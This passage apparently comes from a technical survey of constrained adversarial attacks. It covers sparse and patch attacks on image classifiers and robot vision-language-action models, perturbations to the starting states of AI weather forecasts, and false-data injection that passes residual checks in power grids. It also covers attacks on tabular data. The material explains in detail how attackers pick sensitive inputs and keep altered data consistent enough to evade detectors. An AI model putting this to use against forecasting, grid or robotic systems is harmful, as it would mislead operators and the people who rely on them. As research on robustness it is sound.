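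One remedy is a tapered mask, which falls from one to zero near the border, such as (⅓, ⅔, 1, 1, ⅔, ⅓) across a region six cells wide. If no entry of p exceeds c, the outermost cells can change by at most c/3. Without a limit on p, the attack could cancel the taper by tripling p at the edge. The attacker should treat the mask as a change of variable and apply it only once. WAAPO multiplies δ by its mask of ones and zeros after every update, but doing this with a tapered mask would shrink δ in the outermost cells to a third of its size each time.

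A tapered mask doesn't remove roughness inside the region, so the attacker may also blur p before multiplying by M, or apply a smaller mask first and blur afterwards. If the four middle cells in the example were allowed, masking to the inner two and then blurring would give (0, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0), which is smooth and stays inside the region. However, this second method requires the changes near the region's border to be weak.

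Another remedy is to alternate between projections until both constraints hold. This needs true projections, and a blur is not one. Each round of blurring and masking multiplies the two middle cells by 0.75, so after ten rounds they are at 5.6% of their original values, and eventually the perturbation vanishes.

A projection onto the perturbations whose neighbouring values differ by at most 0.5 can replace the blur. Applied to (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), it happens to give the same result as the blur, and masking leaves 0.75 in the middle cells, as before. But the next rounds of projection and masking leave 0.625, 0.5625 and 0.53125. These values approach 0.5, and the limit, (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), satisfies both constraints.

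If convex sets share a point, alternating projections between them always converge to a shared point, though not necessarily the nearest one. This guarantee does not hold if one constraint limits the number of changed entries, because the set that constraint defines is not convex.

### SAIF

Sparse attacks on image classifiers have to deal with this problem directly. In *SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022), the attack limits both the number of changed values and the size of each change. It writes the perturbation as s ⊙ p, where s is a mask that the attack learns, and solves

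maximise L(x + s ⊙ p), subject to Σsᵢ ≤ k, 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ 1 and |pᵢ| ≤ ε

Allowing fractions in the mask makes the allowed set convex. SAIF then uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which needs no projection:

1. Compute the gradients with respect to s and p.
2. Find the corner of each allowed set that the gradient favours most. For p, every entry is ε or −ε. For s, the corner has a one at up to k entries where the gradient promises the largest gain, and zeros elsewhere.
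3. Move s and p part of the way towards their corners, with s ← s + η(z − s) for a mask corner z, and likewise for p.
4. Repeat, usually with smaller steps.

Each new point is a weighted average of allowed points, so it stays in the convex set. The step size is η = 1/(2^r · √(t + 1)), where t is the round number, and the attack raises r until the step improves the loss.

However, fractions in the mask weaken the guarantee that at most k values change. Suppose k = 1, the mask is (0, 0, 1), and the favoured corner is (1, 0, 0). A step of ½ towards that corner gives (½, 0, ½), which still adds up to 1 but changes two values. The published algorithm has no final step that rounds the mask, so it does not by itself limit the number of changed values to k, although Imtiaz and colleagues report success rates for perturbations that meet this limit.

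They attacked 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, each with 268,203 values. The table shows how often targeted attacks on Inception-v3 succeeded, with ε on the 0–255 scale, for SAIF and two rivals:

| Largest change (ε) | Values changed (k) | GreedyFool | Homotopy-Attack | SAIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 200 | 1% | 18% | 84% |
| 255 | 600 | 19% | 91% | 100% |
| 100 | 200 | 0.4% | 18% | 66% |
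| 10 | 3,000 | 3% | 58% | 90% |

SAIF took about 15 seconds per picture, compared with 1,500 for Homotopy-Attack. GreedyFool took under two seconds, but first needed more than a week of preparation for each model. In untargeted attacks, SAIF did worse than a competing method only when limited to changing ten values by up to 100 each. When Imtiaz and colleagues removed the limit on the mask, the attack changed every pixel.

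Part of SAIF's lead may come from how it counts changes. Each colour of a pixel counts as a separate value, so changing all three colours uses three of the k changes. Some of the competing methods normally count whole pixels, so they gain nothing by changing fewer colours in a pixel.

### Sparse-PGD

Zhong and Liu take over SAIF's split into a mask and magnitudes, but keep the mask strictly binary. Their attack, Sparse-PGD, writes δ = p ⊙ m, where m has a single entry for all three colours of a pixel. Behind m is an array of continuous scores, m̃, one per pixel. Each round makes three updates:

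p ← clip(p + α · sign(gₚ))

m̃ ← m̃ + β · gₘ/‖gₘ‖₂

m ← 1 for the k largest entries of sigmoid(m̃), 0 for the rest

Here gₚ and gₘ are the gradients for the magnitudes and the scores, α and β are step sizes, and the clipping keeps x + p between 0 and 1. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first and third updates are projections, so the final perturbation always satisfies both limits.

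Suppose the scores are 2, 0.5, 0.3 and −1, and k = 2. The sigmoid gives 0.88, 0.62, 0.57 and 0.27, so the first two pixels enter the mask. Raising the third score to 0.4 leaves the mask unchanged, while raising it to 0.6 replaces the second pixel with the third. Most small updates don't change the mask, so its gradient is useless. Sparse-PGD ignores the selection when it computes gₘ and uses only the slope of the sigmoid, so a score rises if including that pixel would probably increase the loss. If the mask has not changed for three rounds and the attack still fails, Sparse-PGD resets the scores to random values.

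The magnitudes have a similar problem. Pixels outside the mask have no effect on the loss, so their magnitudes are not updated, and a pixel that later enters the mask starts with an arbitrary change. Zhong and Liu therefore run a second version, which uses sigmoid(m̃) in place of m when it computes gₚ. This improves all the magnitudes, including those of pixels outside the mask. The first version is better at refining the current choice of pixels, and the second is better at finding new ones.

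They tested the attacks on CIFAR-10, allowing changes to 20 of the 1,024 pixels. The table shows the share of pictures that a classifier still labelled correctly, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Four of the classifiers had undergone adversarial training. Sparse-RS is a black-box attack that relies on random search, and the Sparse-PGD column gives the better of the two versions:

| Classifier trained against | No attack | PGD₀ | SAIF | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS |
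|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.9% | 0.4% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 84.6% | 21.4% | 42.7% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 89.8% | 17.2% | 48.0% | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| ℓ1 attacks | 80.7% | 39.8% | 55.6% | 17.9% | 25.0% |
| Sparse-PGD | 89.8% | 86.1% | 84.9% | 81.7% | 61.8% |

SAIF did worse than PGD₀ on the first four classifiers, the opposite of what Imtiaz and colleagues found on ImageNet. This test differed from theirs in its pictures, its classifiers and its counting of whole pixels.

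In the last row, Sparse-RS fooled the classifier far more often than Sparse-PGD, although it uses no gradients. Training against Sparse-PGD had made the gradients misleading without removing all the weaknesses. Testing that classifier with Sparse-PGD alone would overestimate its accuracy under attack by 20 percentage points. Zhong and Liu therefore combine both versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS in a single test, Sparse-AutoAttack.

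Sparse-PGD can also choose where to put rows, patches or other shapes. It learns a score for each possible position and places the shape wherever the position mask has a one. In a row of six cells, a patch three cells wide has four possible positions. Choosing the first two produces overlapping patches that add up to (1, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0), and the attack lowers the twos to one because the final mask must be binary. With a single patch of 5 by 5 pixels, the attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier from 93.9% to 1.7%.

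None of this limits how much a chosen pixel changes, and Zhong and Liu acknowledge that people can still see the changes. They also cap the size of each change for what they call adversarial watermarks, which are faint shapes such as a circle or a letter.

### Later sparse attacks

The attack in *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) does not fix k in advance. It looks for the smallest number of changes that fools the classifier, by minimising

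L(x + δ) + (1/d) · Σ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ)

where d is the number of input values and σ is 0.001. Each term of the sum is a smooth substitute for counting: it is 0 for an unchanged value, 0.09 for a change of 0.01, 0.91 for a change of 0.1 and almost 1 for a change of 0.5. The loss L drops to zero as soon as the classifier is wrong, and from then on the attack only tries to reduce the count.

After each step, σ-zero also applies a projection that sets every change smaller than a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the classifier is wrong and lowers it otherwise. Cinà and colleagues removed the parts of the attack one at a time and found that the projection made the perturbation sparse. With the penalty alone, the attack changed every input value slightly.

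They compared σ-zero with Sparse-PGD and other attacks that have a fixed budget, and report that it won in 17 of 18 configurations. The table shows the share of pictures on which each attack succeeded, with the better version of Sparse-PGD:

| Classifier | Values changed | Sparse-PGD | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks | 24 | 64.8% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 attacks (C3) | 24 | 36.2% | 38.7% |
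| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 attacks (C4) | 24 | 55.9% | 55.7% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 100 | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| ImageNet, the most resistant of four | 100 | 66.3% | 78.8% |

The stated exception is C4, where Sparse-PGD was slightly ahead. Sparse-RS also beat σ-zero on one classifier of handwritten digits at the smallest budget, by 98.9% to 98.1%.

σ-zero generally outperforms Sparse-PGD when each colour counts as a separate value. Sparse-PGD was designed to count pixels, a setting that Cinà and colleagues did not test. They also compared σ-zero with the attacks in Sparse-AutoAttack one at a time, not with the whole set. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* still describes Sparse-AutoAttack as the most powerful sparse attack, but does not mention σ-zero in its comparison of sparse attacks.

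## What each constraint costs in attack strength

Every constraint takes some perturbations away from the attacker, so it can never strengthen the best possible attack and usually weakens it. A linear approximation gives a rough idea of how much. For small changes, each input value has a sensitivity gᵢ, which is how far the attacker's goal moves per unit of change in that value, and the effects add up:

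effect ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Suppose an attacker wants a higher wind forecast for London. If raising one temperature over Ireland by 1 K adds 0.2 m/s to that forecast, the forecast's sensitivity to that temperature is 0.2 m/s per K.

These sensitivities are the gradient that white-box attacks already compute. Meteorologists calculate them with adjoint models, which are companion programs to physics-based forecasting models, to trace forecast errors back to the starting state (*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, 2026). *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024) uses the same linear approximation to find which changes to the starting state would produce a chosen change in rainfall.

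### Few variables and small regions

Suppose no value may change by more than ε. The attacker does best by moving every value the full distance in the direction that its sensitivity favours, which gives

largest effect = ε · Σ|gᵢ|

where the sum covers only the values that the attacker may change. With an ℓ2 budget B, the best perturbation is proportional to the sensitivities, and

largest effect = B · √(Σgᵢ²)

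over the same values.

Suppose an input has 5 channels of 100 cells each, every sensitivity is 1, and ε is 0.1. For a fair comparison, let B be 2.24, the ℓ2 length of a perturbation that changes all 500 values by 0.1.

| What the attacker may change | Values | Effect with ε = 0.1 | Effect with B = 2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| One channel | 100 | 10 | 22.4 |
| 20 cells of that channel | 20 | 2 | 10 |

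When the change to each value is limited, confining the attack to 20 cells makes it 25 times weaker. To restore its strength to 50, the attacker would have to change each cell by 2.5 instead of 0.1. If the values are standardised, that means a change of 2.5 standard deviations instead of one nobody would notice.

The loss looks milder under an ℓ2 budget, at only fivefold, because the attacker can use the budget freed from the other 480 cells to change each of the 20 by 0.5. But an effect of 50 still requires changing each of the 20 cells by 2.5, however the budget is measured.

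Real sensitivities vary. If the 20 cells had a sensitivity of 10 and the rest stayed at 1, the full attack would have an effect of 0.1 × (480 + 200) = 68 and the confined one an effect of 20. The loss under the limit on each value falls from 25-fold to 3.4-fold. Under the ℓ2 budget it nearly disappears, since √2,000 is about 10% less than √2,480. An attacker who can find the sensitive cells loses little attack strength by leaving the others unchanged, which is why so much of the effort in attacks such as Sparse-PGD goes into learning the mask.

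### Smoothness

A constant change d has an effect of d · Σgᵢ, so positive and negative sensitivities cancel. If the sensitivities of four neighbouring cells are 1, −1, 1 and −1, a constant change has no effect, however large it is, while changes of 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1 have an effect of 0.4. If neighbouring changes may differ by at most 0.05, the largest possible effect is 0.1, from changes of 0.025, −0.025, 0.025 and −0.025, so the smoothness limit reduces the effect by three-quarters.

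The smoothness limit weakens the attack much less if the sensitivities change sign less often. For eight cells with sensitivities of 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 and −1, the same two limits allow the perturbation 0.1, 0.1, 0.075, 0.025, −0.025, −0.075, −0.1 and −0.1. Its effect is 0.6, a quarter less than the 0.8 possible without the smoothness limit.

Weather models seem to be closer to the second example, at least for large storms. In *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models*, Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025) computed how the error in a forecast of Hurricane Ian depended on the starting state. At a height of about 5.5 km, a slightly stronger westerly wind at 18°N would have reduced the error, as would a slightly weaker one at 22°N. Strengthening the wind at both latitudes would therefore have little effect on the error. An attacker who wanted to increase it would weaken the wind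 in the south and strengthen it in the north. The two latitudes are about 440 km apart, which is barely more than one grid step in their coarse model, ConvCastNet, but 16 steps on a quarter-degree grid, where the attacker could make the change gradually.

Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, provide stronger evidence, although they study predictability rather than attacks. They searched for the changes to the starting state that most disturb typhoon forecasts by FuXi, an AI model with a quarter-degree grid. In every round of the search, they removed all detail finer than about 200 km, or eight grid steps, from the gradient. The resulting perturbation was still strong enough to move the forecast position of Typhoon Chanthu by more than 1,400 km after five days. They report no unfiltered search, so it is unknown exactly how much the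 smoothing weakened the perturbation.

### Values near their bounds

A value already at its upper bound can only go down, so it contributes nothing if its sensitivity is positive and the attacker wants to raise the forecast. More generally, a value with room r in the useful direction contributes min(ε, r) · |gᵢ|. For example, if ε is 5 percentage points, a relative humidity of 98% can rise by only 2 points before reaching its maximum of 100%, so it contributes 40% of what it would without the bound. Bounds weaken an attack most in variables that often sit at a limit, such as rainfall in dry regions, and very little in temperature.

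Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, measured the cost for images. They made visible patches of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the picture, that were meant to fool Inception v3 wherever someone placed them. Some patches could take any numerical value, including colours that no screen can display, while others had to stay in the normal range. They put 14 patches of each kind in the corner of 100 new photographs:

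| Result | Any value | Normal pixel range |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's label with at least 90% confidence | 43% | 28.3% |
| Attacker's label ranked first | 89% | 74.1% |
| Original label no longer ranked first | 100% | 78.9% |

The bound weakened the attack but left it effective. Karmon and colleagues enforced it by clipping the patch after every step.

### Few pixels, with a limit on each

Sparse attacks on images usually compensate for using few pixels by changing them drastically, which makes them easy to see. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, tested what happens when the attacker cannot do that. Their rule lets a pixel become brighter or darker, but not change colour freely, and ties the size of the change to how much the picture already varies around it:

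new value = (1 + λσ) · old value, with −κ ≤ λ ≤ κ

σ is the square root of the smaller of two standard deviations, one taken over the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours and the other over the pixel and its two vertical neighbours. A pixel in a clear sky has a σ of zero and cannot change. The same is true of a pixel on a perfectly horizontal or vertical edge, where a change would stand out.

They used two kinds of attack. CornerSearch needs only the classifier's scores. It sets each pixel in turn to eight extreme colours, ranks the results by how far they push the classifier towards a mistake, and then tries random combinations of the highest-ranked changes. The other kind is projected gradient descent, with PGD₀ as the version for unrestricted pixels. For pixels under the rule, they adapted both attacks. The table shows the share of pictures that ordinary classifiers still labelled correctly,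 so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Pictures | Change to each pixel | Pixels allowed | CornerSearch | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unrestricted | 10 | 2.2% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Limited | 100 | 52.4% | 27.6% |
| Handwritten digits | Unrestricted | 15 | 9.2% | 3.6% |
| Handwritten digits | Limited | 50 | 80.4% | 49.2% |

Without an attack, the classifiers correctly labeled about 88% of CIFAR-10 images and 99% of the digits. On CIFAR-10, changing ten times as many pixels did not offset the effect of the limit.

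The linear formula helps to explain why. Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.5 and its neighbours are 0.4 and 0.6. With κ at 0.4, as in the CIFAR-10 tests, the rule lets the pixel change by about 0.06, while an unrestricted pixel can change by 0.5. Ten unrestricted pixels can therefore change by a total of 5, and 100 restricted pixels by a total of 6. The two attacks would be about equally strong if all pixels were equally sensitive, but the ten most sensitive pixels affect the output more than the next ninety, and some of the most sensitive may lie in flat areas, where the rule forbids any change.

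Projected gradient descent always changed all of the 100 pixels allowed, while CornerSearch usually changed only a few. Changing all 100 made projected gradient descent stronger but easier to see.

### Success and patch size

The strength of an image attack also depends on the size of the region it can change. Karmon and colleagues cite a 2017 attack by Brown and colleagues that needed about 10% of the picture to succeed in about 90% of tests, and about 35% if the patch had to be disguised. In their own experiments, a patch with unrestricted values, made for one picture and one location, covered only 2% of the picture and produced the attacker's label in 91% of cases. But moving such a patch by a single pixel restored the original label.

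*Minority Reports Defense* (2020) tested several sizes on small greyscale pictures, with a separate patch for each picture. Of the more recent work, *IAP* (2025) tries to make patches invisible to people, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) attacks the camera images of a robot controlled by OpenVLA, a model that turns pictures and instructions into movements. Success rose with size in all of them:

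| Attack | Smaller patch | Larger patch |
|---|---|---|
| *Minority Reports Defense*, digits | 19% success at 2% of the picture | 80% at 8% |
| *Minority Reports Defense*, clothing | 27% at 2% | 60% at 5% |
| *IAP* | 72% at 2% | 99% at 14% |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | 77% at 2% | 99% at 5% |

The rows differ in their models, pictures and definitions of success, so only the trend within each row is meaningful.

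Attack strength often rises steeply over a narrow range of patch sizes and then levels off. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, patches of up to 1% had modest success, and repeated runs differed most between 2% and 3%. This fits the linear picture, because a classifier's label changes only once the patch's combined effect passes a threshold, and enlarging a patch already well above that threshold gains nothing. *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) may show this leveling off. LaVAN-style patches on VGG-19 at full numerical precision succeeded 89% of the time at 8 by 8 pixels and 91% at 12 by 12.

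An attacker who lacks access to the model needs a larger patch. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) computes patches on one robot model and uses them against another. The second robot completed about 80% of its tasks when the patch covered 3% of the picture, 62% at 5%, 39% at 7% and 21% at 10%. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports more failures for every robot model as the patch grows from 2% to 10%.

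A larger region lets the attacker make smaller changes within it. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) varied the patch size and the limit on how much each pixel could change, and found that raising either increased success. In *IAP*, larger patches were also less noticeable, because the changes were spread over more pixels. Shrinking the region leaves fewer places to look, but the attacker must then make the remaining changes more conspicuous or accept a weaker effect.

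A patch's success depends on its position as well as its size. In *Minority Reports Defense*, a digit that was vulnerable to a 6 by 6 patch could be attacked at an average of 41 of the 529 possible positions, so a patch placed at random would usually fail. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) also reports that optimising the position significantly improved success.

An attacker may want a forecast to reach a particular number. Unlike changing a label, this involves no threshold to cross, so a weaker attack leaves the forecast further from the target. WAAPO's patch changed the forecast for South America but did not produce the intended temperatures. FABLE stayed closer to the original input than rival methods but had larger errors in the target area.

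### How far a confined change reaches in a forecast

A mask drawn tightly around the target suits a forecast for tomorrow but may miss most of the sensitive values for a forecast five days ahead, because the altered region has to influence the target through several days of moving weather. At 10 m/s, air travels about 860 km a day, so the air that will be over a city in five days may now be more than 4,000 km away. Atmospheric waves can carry an influence even faster. This problem doesn't arise in a photograph, where a patch and the object it hides from the classifier are part of the same still picture.

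Pu and colleagues optimised perturbations for different forecast lead times for Typhoon Chanthu, keeping the budget fixed. Each perturbation did the most damage at the lead time it was optimised for. The one optimised for 24 hours was concentrated near the centre of the storm, where it changed some winds by more than 2 m/s. It pushed the forecast track noticeably north during the first two days, but its influence then faded. The one optimised for five days reached from the western Pacific to western China, with changes more than 2,000 km from the storm.

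A longer lead time also gives small changes more time to grow, so an attacker can use smaller ones, though they may have to cover a larger area. Pu and colleagues limited the energy of the perturbation to 0.4 m²/s², which they consider close to the normal error in the starting state. If this is an average over the region and its depth, as the units suggest, it corresponds to a typical wind change of at most 0.9 m/s, or a typical temperature change of about 0.5 K if the winds stay the same. WAAPO's patch attack changed temperatures by around 12 K.

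Pu and colleagues found that the same perturbation also grew in WRF, a physics-based model, and again moved the track by more than 1,400 km. In both models, the perturbation for Chanthu grew more than random noise of equal size and more than patterns taken from FuXi's 36-hour forecast errors.

For Chanthu, a larger ℓ2 budget changed the shape of the perturbation as well as its strength, whereas the linear formula predicts that only the strength would change. An energy budget of 0.1 m²/s² produced changes mainly within about 600 km of the storm, and a budget of 0.8 extended them to the mid-latitudes over western China. Quadrupling the energy from 0.1 to 0.4 only doubles the size of the changes, yet the track error rose from under 400 km to over 1,400 km. An attacker with a larger budget who relies on sensitivities calculated for tiny changes can therefore target the wrong region.

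Each of these perturbations covered only part of the globe. Pu and colleagues changed only winds and temperatures above the lowest part of the atmosphere, between the equator and 60°N and between 100°E and 180°E. This region is just under 10% of the Earth's surface, not much more than the roughly 8% covered by WAAPO's patch. A perturbation confined to a region of this size can still have a large effect. However, Pu and colleagues used about half of FuXi's 70 channels and tried only to make the forecast as wrong as possible. WAAPO had the much harder task of matching a complete target map by changing one channel.

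Some target forecasts may be impossible to produce within the perturbation limit. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) describes an attack on the cyclone tracks forecast by GraphCast, which produces 38 steps from only two starting states. The attack sometimes failed to produce the desired track, possibly for this reason. Changing the starting state can still greatly alter a forecast ten days ahead, though not necessarily into any forecast the attacker chooses. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Vonich and Hakim found corrections to the starting state that reduced GraphCast's ten-day errors by 86%.

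#### Spatial mixing

Arif and colleagues suspect that spatial mixing weakened their patch attack. Similar mixing occurs in image classifiers. In one classifier that Croce and Hein tested, sparse attacks changed 0.21% of the input values on average but 19.45% of the values in the last hidden layer.

Although the network mixes information between regions, a change in one region may have only a weak effect elsewhere, because the model has also learned which parts of the atmosphere affect one another. Perkan and colleagues tested this by replacing ConvCastNet's tropical forecast with the true weather at every step. After eight days, the benefit had spread only about 10 to 15 degrees of latitude beyond the tropics, and the mid-latitude forecast had hardly improved. Correcting the stratosphere or the lowest part of the atmosphere instead improved mid-latitude forecasts substantially.

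This evidence suggests that an attacker confined to the tropics would struggle to change next week's forecast for northern Europe. However, the test is indirect because it removed ordinary errors, whereas an attacker would choose a more harmful pattern. The gradients also showed that mid-latitude forecasts were still somewhat sensitive to tropical humidity.

#### Choosing sensitive locations

The best region to perturb depends on the weather that day. For Hurricane Ian, Perkan and colleagues found that forecast errors up to eight days ahead depended mostly on winds over the Caribbean. By days 10 and 12, the sensitive area had spread to the Pacific, Asia and Europe. Among the 12 typhoons that Pu and colleagues studied, the best five-day perturbation for Chan-hom stayed mainly around the storm, while for Maysak the changes more than 2,000 km from the centre were as large as those near it. An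 attacker who could alter only one fixed region would have had a much better chance with Chan-hom.

The choice of variable also affects an attack's strength. Perkan and colleagues found that forecast errors were far more sensitive to sea surface temperature than to land or ice temperature. If FourCastNet behaves similarly, a temperature attack over a continent would be weaker than one over the ocean, even before any other constraint applies.

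Researchers have several ways to find sensitive locations. In *Instability-Aware Perturbations of Extreme Events in an AI Weather Foundation Model*, Liu, Huang and Lall (2026) look for places where similar states of the atmosphere drift apart fastest. In one case study with the Aurora model, imitating the heat released by cloud seeding at such places upstream reduced a storm's forecast intensity at landfall. In *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, Winkler and Denhard (2025) find patterns that grow from the very start of the forecast by running the Pangu-Weather model repeatedly on slightly altered states, which requires no gradients.

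Forecasters look for these locations to observe them better. *ML-Physical Fusion Models Are Accelerating the Paradigm Shift in Operational Typhoon Forecasting* (2025) ranks grid points by their sensitivity, treats the top 10% as the sensitive area, and tests using satellite observations there every 30 km instead of every 120 km. The closer spacing allows up to 16 times as many observations in the same area. If a forecasting centre does this, the places where an attack is strongest would also have the most genuine data to contradict a false value.

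## Physical ranges and the relations between variables

A false value can conflict with genuine data because it is physically impossible, unlikely for its place and season, or inconsistent with the other variables.

Impossible values are the easiest to rule out. Rainfall cannot be negative, and relative humidity should stay between 0 and 100%, though it can slightly exceed 100% inside clouds. An attacker can enforce limits like these by clipping the values.

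A physically possible value can still be implausible for its place and time. A temperature of 30 °C is ordinary in Cairo in July but unheard of in Oslo in January. A forecaster can test for this by subtracting the local average for the time of year and dividing by the local standard deviation. Suppose the local standard deviation is 3 K and the standard deviation over the whole globe and year is about 20 K. A 6 K change is then 2 local standard deviations, but only 0.3 in the standardised values that a weather model uses.

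Values that are ordinary one at a time may also not belong together. Away from the equator and the ground, the wind roughly balances the pressure:

wind speed ≈ (pressure difference / distance) / (f · ρ)

Here ρ is the density of the air, and f reflects the Earth's rotation and increases with latitude. At 45° latitude, with a density of 1.2 kg/m³, a pressure difference of 1 hPa over 100 km corresponds to a wind of about 8 m/s. If an attacker raises the difference to 3 hPa and leaves the wind at 8 m/s, each value is plausible by itself, but the balance gives a wind of about 24 m/s.

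Temperature and humidity also constrain each other. If an attacker cools air from 20 °C and 80% relative humidity to 8 °C without removing any water vapour, the relative humidity rises to about 175%, because cold air can hold much less vapour. Whether a range check catches this depends on which humidity variable the model uses. GraphCast uses specific humidity, the mass of vapour per kilogram of air, which would stay the same and look normal. FourCastNetv2, a successor to FourCastNet, uses relative humidity, which would stay at 80% if the attacker changed only the temperature. The implied amount of vapour would then fall by more than half, which could contradict the model's separate variable for the total vapour in the column.

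Arif and colleagues write that perturbations should not violate the physical laws of weather fields, but neither WAAPO nor the attack by Deng and colleagues requires the variables to be consistent with one another.

### Fewer changes, more contradictions

Suppose three sensors measure x, y and x + y, and they read 10, 5 and 15. An attacker who wants x to look like 12 could change only the first reading, but 12, 5 and 15 would fail a check that the third reading is the sum of the other two. Changing the third reading to 17 as well would pass the check. This second perturbation changes two readings instead of one and has a larger ℓ2 length (2.8 instead of 2), so a limit on either quantity could rule it out while allowing the perturbation that the check would catch.

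Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, give the general condition for linear relations. Let the readings be

z = Hx + e

where x holds the unknown quantities, H describes how each reading depends on them, and e is measurement error. The check finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, then raises an alarm if the residual ‖z − Hx̂‖ exceeds a threshold τ. If the original readings pass, so do the altered readings z + a whenever

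a = Hc

for some vector c. Such a change moves the estimate by c, and therefore moves the fitted readings by Hc. That is exactly how far the actual readings moved, so the residual stays the same.

In the sensor example, c = (2, 0) gives a = (2, 0, 2), the change that passes the check. Changing only the first sensor does not have this form. The best fit is then x = 11.33 and y = 4.33, which leaves an error of 0.67 at every sensor and a residual of 1.15. Because the three errors are equally large, the check can detect a problem but can't identify the false sensor.

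The condition also determines how few readings a consistent change can alter. With m readings and n unknowns, Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker who can alter more than m − n readings can always find a consistent change. If the attacker can alter only m − n or fewer, one may not exist. Here m − n is 1, so an attacker can make a consistent change using any two sensors (12, 3 and 15 also add up). No change to a single sensor is consistent.

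Real sensors are noisy, so a check has to tolerate small discrepancies. If the original readings fit perfectly and the tolerance τ is 0.5, the attacker can change the first sensor's reading alone by up to 0.87. A small contradiction can therefore be mistaken for noise, as in the attack by Imgrund and colleagues. A large change to one variable, like WAAPO's temperature-only perturbation, needs matching changes in other variables to pass the check.

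Readings that are consistent with each other at one moment may still not be enough to hide an attack. If earlier readings led the operator to expect 10, 5 and 15, a jump to 12, 5 and 17 could look odd even though the first two still sum to the third. *Distributed Dynamic State-Input Estimation for Power Networks of Microgrids* (2021) makes this point about residual tests, which only compare readings taken at the same time. Comparing readings with predicted ones makes an attack easier to detect.

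A sparsity limit could count groups of related variables instead of single channels, so that an attack can change related variables consistently. For a false storm, the group would include at least wind and pressure. More of the altered maps could then be inspected, but they would be consistent with one another.

### What a relation costs the attacker

*ConAML* (2020) studies attacks on industrial systems whose sensor readings must satisfy linear equations. In its example, two readings, x = 0.4 and y = 1.2, are bound by the equation 2x + y = 2. Any perturbation must satisfy 2δ₁ + δ₂ = 0, so if x rises by 0.1, y must fall by 0.2.

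How much this weakens an attack depends on the sensitivities. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, the linear approximation from the previous section gives:

| Sensitivities | Best effect without the relation | Best effect with it |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.45 |
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 0 |

In the first row, the attacker's best perturbation already satisfies the relation. In the last row, the effects of any consistent change on the loss cancel out, at least to a first approximation. *ConAML* reports that an attacker can still increase the loss under such equations, but more slowly.

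### Loans, network traffic and other tables

Attacks on tabular data, where each row might describe a loan application or a network connection, have to deal with many kinds of relations between variables. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) gives the example of a loan application, in which the number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts. Researchers often ignore such rules. A literature review, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), found that relations between features were the least frequently enforced type of constraint, appearing in 28 studies. In 14 studies, researchers wrote the rules by hand from knowledge of the field.

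*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) distinguishes relations from three simpler kinds of constraint: features the attacker cannot change, upper and lower limits, and types such as whole numbers. It compares three gradient attacks. LowProFool ignores relations. CPGD adds a penalty to the loss for each broken relation. CAPGD keeps the penalties and adds adaptive step sizes, momentum, a second, random starting point and a repair step. If one feature must equal a formula of others, the repair step recalculates that feature after each update. In the sensor example, it would change 12, 5 and 15 to 12, 5 and 17.

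The table shows the accuracy of one classifier, TabTransformer, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. An input that breaks any rule counts as a failed attack:

| Data | Relations | No attack | LowProFool | CPGD | CAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing links | 14 linear | 93.6% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% |
| Intensive-care patients | 30 linear | 75.5% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 48.0% |
| Loans | Some nonlinear | 69.5% | 69.2% | 69.5% | 27.1% |
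| Botnet traffic | 360 linear | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Penalties alone achieved almost nothing. CAPGD did much better on three datasets, though its repair step comes last in each round and could push a perturbation back over its budget.

No gradient attack fooled any of the five classifiers tested on the botnet data, but valid attacks existed, so the data's 360 relations did not protect the models. Simonetto and colleagues combined CAPGD with MoEvA2, an evolutionary attack that repeatedly varies a population of candidate inputs and keeps the best. The combination lowered one classifier's accuracy by 96.1 percentage points more than CAPGD alone did. That drop must have been on the botnet data, because only there was accuracy still that high after CAPGD.

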